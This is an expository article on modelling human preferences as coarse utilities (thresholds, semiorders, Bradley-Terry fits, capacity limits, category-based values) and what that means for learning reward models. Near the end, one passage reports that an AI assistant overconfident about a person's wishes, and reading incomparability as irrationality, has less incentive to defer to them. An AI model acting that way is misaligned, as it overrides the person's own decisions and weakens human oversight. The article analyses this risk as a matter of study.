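# Modelling Human Preferences as Coarse Utilities: Why People's Evaluations Are Imprecise and How to Learn from Them

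## What a coarse utility is

A coarse utility is a model of a person's preferences that sorts options into a limited number of levels of value and treats all options at the same level as equally good. For example, a reader who rates novels from one to five stars may give hundreds of them four stars, and the stars alone do not rank those novels against each other. People often cannot say which of two options is better, or give the same rating to options that differ, for reasons such as limited perception or limited patience. Standard methods for learning preferences assume much finer judgment, and a coarse utility is one way to relax that assumption.

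### Utility, value learning and reward models

A utility is a number that stands for how good an option is to a person, with higher numbers for better options. Economists treat it as a summary of the person's preferences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for such a summary to exist when the set of options is finite. The first, asymmetry, is that a person who prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x. The second, negative transitivity, is that a person who does not prefer x to z, and does not prefer z to y, does not prefer x to y. If both hold, we can assign a number u to each option so that the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as utilities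 of 1, 20 and 21.

Negative transitivity also implies that ties are transitive. If a person has no preference between x and z, and none between z and y, then they have none between x and y. Much of what follows depends on whether real ties behave this way.

Nobody observes a utility directly. Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their judgments. Most of these judgments are ratings or comparisons. A rating is a judgment of one option on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars. A comparison is a judgment of which of two options is better, and some designs also allow a tie or a degree of preference, such as "slightly better".

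In artificial intelligence, developers use such judgments to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. They then train the system to produce high-scoring outputs. The two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that this method, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour) and direct preference optimization (training on comparisons without a separate reward model) all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

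### The Bradley-Terry model and the precision it assumes

To learn a utility from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how utilities give rise to answers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two utilities. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.7 gives about 67%, 1.4 gives about 80%, and 5 gives more than 99%.

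Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe how researchers use this formula to fit a reward function to people's comparisons of short stretches of an agent's behaviour. For each comparison, the researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's answer. They then search for the reward function that minimises the sum of these values. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic curve, but they prefer to calculate the difference from a measure of how far the behaviour departs from optimal decisions, rather than from the usual sum of rewards.

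The curve rises everywhere, so any difference in utility, however small, shifts the choice probability. A difference of 0.01 moves it from 50% to 50.25%. One would have to repeat the same question about 40,000 times before a shift of that size equalled one standard error, yet in the formula it is a real feature of the person.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes more of people than it may seem to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains that a person would need a perfect estimate of the reward to follow the rule perfectly. Such a person would still make mistakes, but at exactly the frequencies the rule prescribes. Jamison and Lau (1973) made a similar point about economic theory in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, noting that the usual assumption of a weak order, a ranking in which ties are transitive, implies "virtually perfect discriminating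 power" in the individual.

The models that Knox and colleagues study give "no preference" a probability of zero. When a person does give that answer, it counts as half a vote for each option. One hundred answers of "no preference" between A and B therefore contribute the same sum of logarithms as fifty votes for A and fifty for B. The fitted Bradley-Terry model is the same in both cases, although a unanimous tie and an even split need quite different explanations.

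### The formal definition

A coarse utility works in two steps. Let K be the number of levels. First, a function c assigns each option x to one of K cells. The cells do not overlap and together cover all the options, so they form a partition. Second, a function ℓ gives each cell a level, with ℓ(1) < ℓ(2) < … < ℓ(K). The coarse utility of x is then

U(x) = ℓ(c(x))

Modellers often assume that each option also has an underlying value v, its fine-grained worth to a person who could evaluate it fully. Thresholds on that scale separate the cells. With thresholds at 1 and 2 and levels 0, 1 and 2, options worth 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.5 receive levels 0, 0, 1 and 2. Coarsening removes the 0.7 difference between the first two options but turns the 0.2 difference between the second and third into a whole level.

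A coarse utility does not need an underlying value, since the definition requires only cells and levels. A diner might sort a menu into dishes with meat and dishes without, prefer those without, and care about nothing else. Andreadis (2019) built a recommendation model of this kind in *Coarse preferences*, in which hidden categories divide the options into classes of equal preference. A modeller may assume one set of cells for all users (a population-level partition) or a separate set for each (a per-user partition). In an earlier talk, Andreadis (2016) used per-user partitions and treated each one as the user's own representation of the options.

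A coarse utility satisfies asymmetry and negative transitivity, so it is a utility in the ordinary sense, but with many more ties than usual. Most statistical models of utility do not allow exact ties. Benavoli and Azzimonti show this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that serve as a starting assumption about an unknown utility. Under their assumptions, the event u(x) = u(y) has probability zero for two different options. If the data include both "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x", Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. More data cannot fix this, so someone who wants exact ties has to build the cells into the model.

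The spacing of the levels matters when they are averaged, as in evaluating a gamble. Levels of 0, 1 and 2 imply the same choices as levels of 0, 1 and 10 when every outcome is guaranteed. But an even gamble between the worst and best levels is worth 1 on the first scale, which ties with the middle level, and 5 on the second, which easily beats it. Rankings of guaranteed outcomes alone do not determine which spacing is correct.

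The term "coarse utility" has had other uses. Liu and Shenoy (1995), in *A Theory of Coarse Utility*, used it for a utility that arises when people approximate a complicated choice with simpler gambles, each with two outcomes. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2025) is closer to the sense used here, because its players group payoffs and treat those in the same group as equal, but it studies whether this gives a player a strategic advantage.

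### Thresholds on value and thresholds on differences

A threshold can be put in two natural places, which produce different kinds of ties. The definition above puts cut-offs on value itself, so two options tie when their values fall between the same cut-offs, and these ties are transitive.

A thought experiment by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce suggests that many real ties are not transitive. In the version in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016), a person receives two cups of coffee, one with n grains of sugar and the other with n + 1. Nobody can taste the difference, so the person is indifferent between the cups for any n. If ties were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with a whole bowl of it.

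Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, accordingly developed a theory that permits intransitive ties. In its simplest form, a person finds x better than y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference in value that the person can detect. If neither option exceeds the other by more than δ, they tie. A preference relation with this structure is a semiorder.

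The table compares a just noticeable difference of 1 with a single cut-off at 1 for three options, A, B and C, with underlying values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4. It also gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the same values.

| Pair | Difference in value | Noticeable difference of 1 | Single cut-off at 1 | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | tie | tie | B in 67% of answers |
| B and C | 0.7 | tie | C better | C in 67% of answers |
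| A and C | 1.4 | C better | C better | C in 80% of answers |

No coarse utility can reproduce the third column. If A ties with B and B ties with C, all three are on one level, so A and C must also tie. The two forms also differ in which options they separate. A cut-off at 1 separates 0.99 from 1.01 but merges 0 with 0.99. A noticeable difference of 1 never separates options less than 1 apart, wherever they lie on the scale.

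For someone who wants to learn the underlying value, the more important difference between a semiorder and a cut-off is whether the order of tied options can be recovered. Luce proved that a semiorder induces a finer ranking with transitive ties. Dziewulski states the rule, which ranks x above y if some third option z loses to x and ties with y, or ties with x and beats y. In the example, B and A tie, but C beats A and only ties with B, so B ranks above A. The same reasoning places C above B, which gives the full order of the three values. With the cut-off, A and B lie in one cell and compare identically with every third option, so no set of comparisons can reveal that B has the higher value. Recovery under the semiorder does require a suitable third option and a threshold that stays constant.

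The noticeable difference probably isn't constant. Luce's theory lets it vary with the level of utility. Dziewulski uses a ratio, in the spirit of the psychophysical law that people detect proportional changes in a stimulus, and applies it to supermarket purchases. Of 494 households, 396 made food purchases that no ordinary utility could explain. The median noticeable ratio that would reconcile a household's purchases with a stable taste was about 1.07, meaning a basket had to be 7% larger for the household to notice. On a logarithmic scale, this is a constant difference of about 0.07. I would be cautious about treating 7% as a measurement of perception.

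The method attributes every inconsistency to unnoticed differences, including any caused by a change of taste between shopping trips.

An exact threshold is hard to believe, since a person who is vague about values is unlikely to apply a sharp limit to the difference between them. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with two thresholds. The person never reports a preference when the difference is below the lower threshold, always reports one when it is above the upper threshold, and may or may not report one in between. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, the person in the table would sometimes notice that B is better than A and would always notice that C is. If the upper threshold is at least twice the lower, even strict preferences may not be transitive. For example, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, the person may report preferring B to A and C to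 B, but report no preference between A and C.

### Coarseness, noise and incomparability

When a learner sees no clear winner between two options, the cause may be coarseness, noise or incomparability. Coarseness means the person reports a tie every time. Noise means the person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Incomparability means no ranking exists, typically because the person judges by several conflicting standards. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate incomparability with Alice, who is choosing a temperature for her home. She has one utility for relaxing and another for exercise, and a temperature that is better for one may be worse for the other.

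Repeating the question separates coarseness from noise, provided that the person may answer "no difference". If the design forces a choice, the two are harder to distinguish, because someone who cannot tell the options apart must guess, and the guesses vary. Benavoli and Azzimonti model this case with Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), a smooth curve much like the Bradley-Terry one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ plays a role similar to that of δ. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats σ as a limit of discernibility and contrasts it with proper incomparability, which arises from multiple utility functions.

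Forced choices can distinguish a strict noticeable difference from the Bradley-Terry model, but only with many answers. If two options differ in utility by 0.7, a person with a strict noticeable difference of 1 who guesses at random picks the better one half the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 67%. With ten repetitions, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the two predictions. With a hundred, it is about 5 points.

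Luce's semiorder describes what Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, calls limited discrimination. Luce's 1959 choice model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two options, describes error-prone discrimination. Horan points out that the semiorder doesn't explain how a person chooses between options that tie, and that the 1959 model gives even a hopeless option a positive probability of being chosen.

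Horan's remedy is to combine them, so that coarseness and noise both affect the same person's choices. The person first discards every option that is clearly inferior to another one on offer, then chooses among the rest, which are closer in utility, with the probabilities of the 1959 model. If A, B and C from the table are all available, under the 1959 model alone the person picks them about 14%, 28% and 57% of the time. With a noticeable difference of 1, the person discards A because C is clearly better, then picks B 33% of the time and C 67% of the time.

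Incomparability is harder to tell from coarseness, because both can lead people to say consistently that neither option is better. One check is to improve one option in noticeable steps and see when the tie breaks. Under a coarse utility, one step is enough, because if x ties with y, anything better than x is also better than y. Under a semiorder with a constant threshold, one step may not be enough, but two always are. Suppose x is worth 0, y is worth 0.7 and the noticeable difference is 1. Raising x to 1.1 is a noticeable improvement, but x still ties with y. A second noticeable improvement raises x above 2.1, and it then beats y.

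Incomparability sets no such limit. Suppose Alice scores one heating schedule 5 for relaxing and 1 for exercise, scores another 1 and 5, and prefers a schedule only when it scores higher on both. After four one-point increases to both of the first schedule's scores, which bring them to 9 and 5, she still has no preference between the two.

Hamburger and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person ranks ten options in a chain, each better than the last, and has no preference between any of them and an eleventh, then the upper threshold must be at least 4.5 times the lower one. Longer chains require higher ratios, which makes it less plausible that the person's answers come from a single hidden scale of value.

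The term "incomparable" can be misleading in this literature. Eppstein (2015), in *The Parametric Closure Problem*, follows the custom of order theory and calls two options "incomparable" whenever their utilities lie within the margin of error. Unlike Alice's two schedules, such options do have a ranking by value, but the person fails to detect it.

### Which form suits which kind of judgment

Cut-offs on value are a good way to model ratings, because a person rates one option at a time and has no second option to compare it with. The rating depends on where the option's value falls among the person's cut-offs. A five-star scale needs four cut-offs. People don't apply their cut-offs with perfect consistency, so statisticians usually add noise, most often with a model called ordered logit.

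Thresholds on differences suit graded comparisons, in which a person sees both options and reports how far apart they seem. For example, a model might treat utility differences of up to 1 as "about the same", differences between 1 and 2 as "slightly better", and larger differences as "much better". A plain comparison with no tie allowed doesn't directly show either kind of threshold.

Confusing the two forms can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose someone's cut-off between three and four stars is at 1, and their just noticeable difference is also 1. They give A and B three stars and C four, but when shown B and C side by side, they say the two are about the same. An analyst who turned the stars into comparisons would record that C beats B, and would then find that the person's direct answer contradicts this, even though both answers follow from the same underlying values.

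The model assumes that a person judges each option against a threshold, but someone who rates fifty options in a row may well judge each against the one before. Their ratings would then also reflect differences between consecutive options.

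## Why people evaluate options coarsely

A person may give two options the same rating because they cannot perceive the difference, because a finer judgment isn't worth the effort, because they attach value to kinds of options rather than to each one, or because they have no overall ranking of the two. Their answers can look alike in all of these cases, but the cases need different models, and a finer value to learn may exist in some cases but not in others.

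### Limited capacity

Much of the evidence for a perceptual limit comes from experiments on absolute judgment, in which a person identifies one stimulus at a time and has nothing to compare it with. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews many such experiments. In one, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and identified each by a number. After every answer, the experimenter told them the correct number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did when there were four, and often did when there were five or more.

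Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number. As the experimenter added tones, the information about them in the listener's answers rose to about 2.5 bits and then levelled off. At that limit, a listener can sort tones into about six classes without error, however many tones there are. The limit was about four classes for saltiness, five for loudness and ten for the position of a pointer between two marks. Miller's average over all the stimuli was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 classes.

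In the pointer experiment, observers who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed almost the same amount of information as those who could use only the positions that occurred. Miller saw this kind of limit as support for the seven-point rating scale, which psychologists had long used on the intuition that finer categories add little.

It is less clear which figure applies to a judgment of value. Novels differ in many respects at once, and Miller found that extra attributes raise capacity. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits, less than the 4.8 bits that the two separate capacities add up to. A reader who gives a star rating also has to combine all the attributes into one number, which none of these experiments required.

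A person with a capacity of 2.5 bits may have six cells, or may have no cells and impressions that contain random error. The difference matters a lot to a learner. Suppose the cut-off between three and four stars is at 1, and two novels are worth 0.8 and 0.9. A perfectly consistent reader gives both three stars every time, so repeating the question reveals nothing new. If the reader's impression of each novel instead varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first novel gets four stars about 16% of the time and the second about 31%. With enough independent repetitions, the learner can tell that this reader prefers the second novel, which the consistent reader's ratings would never reveal.

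In experiments on value, unlike experiments on tones, researchers can't look up the correct answer. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021) notes that researchers usually treat a person's ratings of items as their exact values when modelling choices. The paper instead models the person as estimating each item's value from a noisy internal signal, using what they know about how values are distributed. This belongs to work on efficient coding, the hypothesis that the nervous system uses its limited capacity where it is most useful. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (2020) explains that researchers first applied the hypothesis to the senses and later extended it to perceptions of value. If capacity is limited, greater precision in one part of the range means less precision elsewhere.

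Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the idea of limited capacity to the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems. In Cao's model, what a person wants passes through two stages, an internal judgment and then a reported answer, and the narrower stage limits how much information gets through. Suppose the person might want any of M equally likely things, and a learner must identify which one from feedback that carries C bits. In the simplest case, Cao's bound implies that the learner is wrong with a probability of at least

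1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 64 possibilities and Miller's 2.5 bits for pitch, that is 42%. More training data can help the learner interpret the feedback better, but cannot add information to it. However, C is the capacity of all the feedback behind a decision, so the bound may loosen when a person compares the same option with several others, since each answer may add information.

Cao assumes the feedback is based on a definite target. Capacity limits are compatible with that assumption but aren't independent evidence for it. With tones, we know a finer quantity exists because an instrument can measure the frequency.

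### Where to place a few thresholds

If a person can distinguish only a few levels of value, the position of the thresholds between them matters. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) compares placing these thresholds to setting the range of a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle doesn't move, and if it is too low, the needle jumps to the top.

In Robson's model, a person chooses between two options whose values come independently from the same distribution. The person perceives only which cell each option is in. They take the option in the higher cell, and if both are in the same cell they pick at random. Mistakes therefore happen only in ties, and then half the time. If an option falls in the K cells with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the probability of a mistake is

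½ (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

To minimise this, we can write each probability as 1/K plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the sum of the squared probabilities equals 1/K plus the sum of the squared deviations. It is smallest when every deviation is zero, so all the cells are equally probable. The chance of a mistake is then 1/(2K). With five cells, the thresholds lie at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and the person makes a mistake in 10% of choices.

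This criterion gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a serious one. If the aim is instead to maximise the average value of the chosen option, Robson notes, a single threshold belongs at the mean rather than the median. The reason is fairly simple. Let p be the probability of the upper cell, and let m_H and m_L be the average values in the upper and lower cells. The two options fall in different cells with probability 2p(1 − p), and choosing the higher one then gains (m_H − m_L)/2 on average over a random pick. The expected gain is therefore p(1 − p)(m_H − m_L). This equals p(m_H − μ), where μ is the overall mean, or

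∫ (x − μ) f(x) dx, taken over all values x above the threshold

where f is the probability density of values. A threshold above μ leaves out some options that are better than average, and a threshold below μ lets in some that are worse. The gain is largest at μ itself.

For example, suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that low values are common and high ones rare. With a threshold at the median, about 0.69, the person makes a mistake in 25% of choices and loses 0.153 on average compared with perfect choice. With a threshold at the mean, mistakes rise to 27% but the average loss falls to 0.132.

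Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, studies the general version of this problem and finds that utility should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes are serious. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, state the result precisely. When there are many thresholds, minimising mistakes makes the density of thresholds proportional to f, while minimising the expected loss makes it proportional to f^(2/3).

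A rough calculation gives both exponents. Take a narrow cell of width w in a region where the density of values is f. Both options fall in it with probability (fw)², and they then differ by w/3 on average. The cell therefore adds ½(fw)² to the probability of a mistake and f²w³/6 to the expected loss. If g(x) is the share of thresholds per unit of value near x, the cells there have a width of about 1/(Kg). Adding up all the cells gives

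- probability of a mistake ≈ (1/2K) ∫ f²/g dx
- expected loss ≈ (1/6K²) ∫ f²/g² dx

Since g must integrate to 1, the first expression is smallest when g is proportional to f, and the second when g is proportional to f^(2/3). In a region where options are eight times rarer, thresholds are eight times sparser under the first rule but only four times sparser under the second. The second rule keeps thresholds closer together there because a mistake in a wide cell is more serious.

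Both results assume that a fine-grained value exists and that the person perceives it coarsely. A learner can also use them to interpret the levels. If the person minimises mistakes, the top level of five means "in the best fifth of what I usually encounter", and a learner who knows the distribution can translate that into a range of values. If this interpretation is right, the person should use all the levels equally often, which can be tested. A reader who gives most novels four stars does not fit this pattern, unless the novels they rate are unusual among those they come across.

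The two rules describe where a person's thresholds ought to be if the person has them, not how people have been found to behave. Robson and colleagues call the thresholds a technical device that keeps the mathematics tractable. Neural evidence supports the rules only partly. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) examined cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of non-human primates that respond to the value of an offered good. The cells' responses adapt to the range of values available, as the voltmeter analogy would suggest, but they stay close to a straight line even when the optimal curve is not straight. That looks more like resetting the range than like packing thresholds where options are most common.

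### What coarseness costs the chooser

Coarse judgment can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the person has K cells of equal width, which is the best arrangement under both criteria. Two random options fall in the same cell with probability 1/K. Their values then differ by 1/(3K) on average, and a random pick takes the worse one half the time. The expected loss is

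(1/K) × (1/2) × (1/(3K)) = 1/(6K²)

A person with perfect discrimination always picks the better of two options, which is worth 2/3 on average. Picking at random gives 1/2, so judgment can add at most 1/6. The table shows how much of this benefit remains with different numbers of cells.

| Cells | Ties | Mistakes | Average loss | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.042 | 75% |
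| 3 | 33% | 17% | 0.019 | 89% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0.007 | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.002 | 99% |

Dividing options into "good" and "bad" captures three quarters of the benefit of evaluating them exactly. A person with five levels would gain only about 0.002 per choice from a sixth, which may not be worth even a small extra effort. Economists call the study of such trade-offs rational inattention.

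Coarse judgments are a much bigger problem for the learner. If a hundred options are spread evenly over the five cells, 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs are ties, and the person's judgments don't show how to order them. These ties start to matter when someone uses the judgments to pick the best of many options rather than the better of two. The best of a hundred random options is worth about 0.99 on average, while a random pick from the top cell is worth 0.90. The loss is about 0.09, more than thirteen times as large as with two options. Precision that is good enough for everyday choices can therefore be inadequate for training a system that searches through many candidates.

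The finer value does exist in this calculation, and the person would benefit from knowing it, but not enough to justify the effort of working it out. A learner might therefore recover some of it by making precise answers more worthwhile or less tiring to give, which would not work if the limit were purely perceptual.

### Values attached to categories

A person may also judge an option by the category it belongs to. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) describes a newcomer to Paris who faces long, unfamiliar wine lists and simplifies the choice by grouping wines by region and price. The newcomer keeps one estimate of value for each category, such as Bordeaux or Chianti, and updates it after every bottle from that category. Keeping a few estimates takes less memory than keeping one for each of hundreds of wines, and each estimate draws on more experience.

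Cells of this kind need not cover an interval of values. An excellent Bordeaux and a poor one share a cell, while two equally good wines from different regions do not. The previous models cannot represent this because their thresholds always group options with similar values.

In Jehiel and Satpathy's model, the diner chooses among the available categories with logistic probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model but with any number of options. The diner's estimate for a category is the average of their experiences with it, apart from some initial weight on a first guess. The diner's own choices determine which wines go into this average, so it may not settle at the category's average quality.

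Suppose the diner is equally likely to visit a restaurant that has only Bordeaux, one that has only Chianti, or one that has both. Either wine is worth 10 when it is the only one available. When both are available, the Bordeaux is worth 6 and the Chianti 4. If the diner always chose Bordeaux when both were available, the diner's estimate of its value would settle at 8, the average of 10 and 6. The estimate for Chianti would be 10, because the diner would drink it only where there was no Bordeaux. Chianti would then look better, and the diner would switch. If the diner always chose Chianti, the estimates would be 10 for Bordeaux and 7 for Chianti, and the diner would switch back.

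Neither ranking can last. When the diner is very sensitive to differences between the estimates, the two settle at nearly the same value, about 8.4. The diner then chooses Bordeaux in about 65% of visits to mixed restaurants. To an observer, the diner looks nearly indifferent, with some noise, but the Bordeaux in these restaurants is always better by 2. The diner's choices there have an average value of about 5.3, compared with 6 for someone who always chooses the Bordeaux.

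The simple policy "prefer Bordeaux" uses the same two categories and avoids the loss of 0.7 entirely, so the loss does not come from having only two categories. Jehiel and Satpathy separate the loss due to the categories from the loss due to learning in the same way, by comparing the learner with a fully informed chooser who uses the same categories. They also prove that giving some experiences more weight than others cannot, in general, close the gap between the learner and the informed chooser.

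With different numbers, the diner may settle on the wrong ranking. Suppose the wines in the specialised restaurants were worth 0 instead of 10. A diner who always chose Bordeaux in the mixed restaurants would value it at 3 and Chianti at 0, and would keep choosing Bordeaux. But a diner who started with Chianti would value it at 2 and Bordeaux at 0, and would keep choosing the worse wine. With three or more categories, the estimates may never settle.

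An outsider can also exploit the process. Jehiel and Satpathy show how an online platform may profit by promoting only its own brand's best products, because good experiences with them lead people to keep buying the brand's inferior ones. They derive their results mathematically rather than from observed behaviour, so the results show that such patterns can arise but not how common they are.

In this model, every wine has a definite expected value to the diner, but the diner represents only one value for all Bordeaux. Asking more carefully would therefore not reveal the value of a particular Bordeaux. To learn that, a learner would need a record of how much the diner enjoyed each bottle, or would have to persuade the diner to use narrower categories.

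### Ties without a ranking

In the explanations so far, a finer value exists, even if the person cannot perceive it or has never worked it out. When options are incomparable, there is no such value. Alice, for example, has two standards for heating schedules and no overall ranking of them.

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually make people choose between two outputs, without letting them say that they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that this makes people look less rational than they are. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may pick at random and reverse the choice the next time. A learner that assumes the person has a complete ranking of the options would interpret the reversal as an error.

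Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to coarse preferences can add a preference that the person lacks and weaken one that they hold firmly. Suppose a person cannot rank a long, thorough answer A against a short, clear answer B. A third answer, A+, is the same as A except for one corrected mistake. The person always prefers A+ to A but cannot rank A+ against B either, so when forced to choose between B and either version of A, they pick B half the time. With a hundred forced choices for each pair, the best-fitting utilities are about −0.76 for A, 0 for B and 0.76 for A+. These utilities imply that the person prefers A+ to B 68% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and prefers A+ to A only 82% of the time, when the true figure is 100%.

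A coarse utility handles this case no better, because its transitive ties would make A and A+ equal.

Misreading such answers could also make an AI assistant less willing to let a person decide. The same paper discusses an earlier result that an assistant able to either act or defer to a person has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the person wants and regards the person as irrational. An assistant could come to regard the person that way by interpreting incomparability as irrationality.

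*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* treats the missing ranking as a feature of the person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need them. If so, a person asked for a precise rating may create a ranking rather than report one, and could create a different ranking if asked differently. The paper recommends representations such as intervals or several utilities at once. It accepts reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. A coarse utility is probably most defensible in those settings too.

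### Why the cells may not stay fixed

Even when coarseness is the right explanation, people may not use the same partition for every set of options. In Miller's evidence, changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 hardly changed the number of classes that listeners could distinguish. The classes must therefore be narrower when the range is narrower, so two tones that a listener confuses in a wide set may be easy to tell apart in a narrow one. Miller also notes that a person who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when they are in a single series.

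A similar shift occurs with rewards. Robson describes an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999) with monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the monkeys chose between B and C, many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex were more active for B. When they chose between A and B, these neurons responded to A much as they had responded to B before, and to B much as they had responded to C. Their activity depended on which reward was the better of the pair. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) separates the effect of what is present at the same time from the effect of what came before. Either could change how a person rates an option.

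Robson and colleagues propose a simple rule for how thresholds could adapt. Whenever an option falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. Cells in which many options fall therefore shrink and the others grow, until an option is about equally likely to fall in any of them. Smaller steps place the thresholds more accurately but take longer. They suggest that adaptation should be slow when circumstances rarely change, as when someone moves to a new region, and fast in settings like a game of poker for pennies.

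Effort and stakes may change the number of cells as well as their position. In experiments that Miller reports, observers judged the direction of a line after seeing it either very briefly or for five seconds. The longer exposure raised their capacity from 2.8 to 3.3 bits, or from about seven classes to ten. The formula for the average loss suggests how stakes might matter. If values range from 0 to s instead of 0 to 1, the average loss with K cells is s/(6K²). If each cell also takes a fixed effort e per choice, the total s/(6K²) + eK is smallest when K is the cube root of s/(3e). Stakes would therefore have to be eight times higher to double the number of cells. This model assumes constant effort per cell for simplicity, but it suggests that paying raters somewhat more for accuracy may add little precision.

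The number of options also affects how precisely people evaluate them. Frick (2016) cites studies in which consumers who faced larger menus relied more on simplifying rules and chose less accurately. This makes it harder to find the best of a hundred options, because people become less precise as the set grows, and coarse evaluations do the most harm in large sets.

Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that all neural processes are noisy. If they are right, cells with sharp boundaries would only approximate a blurred scale that shifts with experience. The approximation is most plausible within a single session, where a person judges similar options under similar conditions, and riskier when an analyst combines ratings from different times or settings.

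The effect was large in one of Robson and colleagues' simulations, where a simulated person with nine thresholds faced options with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 periods, they changed the distribution to make high values much more common. An option worth 0.5 went from the middle of the utility scale to one of its lowest levels. An analyst who pooled ratings from before and after the change would see two very different scores for the same option, and might conclude that the person was inconsistent or had changed their mind, although the option's underlying value was 0.5 throughout.

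## One partition for everyone or one for each user

Fitting a coarse utility to many people's ratings requires an assumption about what those people have in common. They may divide the options in the same places, agree only on which options are better, agree only on which options belong together, or agree on nothing. This assumption determines how many parameters the model has and whether one person's ratings are evidence about another's preferences.

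### Four kinds of agreement

The table counts the unknowns when 1,000 users rate 100 novels from one to five stars.

| What users share | Unknowns | What combined ratings can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and their order | 100 values, 4 thresholds | The five cells, but no order within them |
| Order, with separate thresholds | 100 values, 4,000 thresholds | A finer order than any one user's |
| Cells, with separate levels | 100 cell labels, 5,000 levels | The cells, if each user's ratings stay together |
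| Nothing | 100,000 cell labels, 5,000 levels | How many users favour one novel over another |

If all users share the same cells in the same order, consistent users give identical ratings, so users after the first provide no new information. More users help only if their ratings contain noise. The noise averages out, and it can expose differences within a cell, as with the reader whose impressions of a novel vary from day to day.

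Users may agree on the order but have their own thresholds. One reader may give five stars to anything enjoyable and another only to a masterpiece. A model of 1,000 users then needs 4,000 thresholds instead of four. Ten ratings from one user are little evidence for placing four thresholds, so modellers usually use statistical methods that assume users are somewhat alike.

Users may also share cells but value them differently. Suppose every diner sorts dishes by whether they contain meat. Half the diners give every meat dish five stars and every meatless dish one star, and the other half do the reverse. Every dish then averages three stars, so the averages don't reveal the two cells. A learner that keeps each diner's ratings together can easily find them, because each diner gives all the meat dishes one rating and all the meatless dishes another. No set of thresholds on a shared scale of value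 could reproduce these ratings. Hidden categories like those in Andreadis's recommendation model could work this way.

When users share nothing, each one needs a separate model, and the combined data show only how many people favour one option over another. Very different populations can produce the same figures. Suppose half the users rank A above B above C, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is the natural compromise. The comparisons would split the same way if half ranked B above A above C and half the reverse, but the compromise would then be A. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that without annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same comparisons. In this example, a second answer from each person would distinguish the two populations,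 because people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the first but prefer C to B in the second.

### An order finer than any user's

Differences between users' thresholds can be useful. Suppose each of three users gives a thumbs up (1) to any item worth more than their own threshold and a thumbs down (0) to the rest.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
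| Lenient user, threshold 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle user, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict user, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean rating | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

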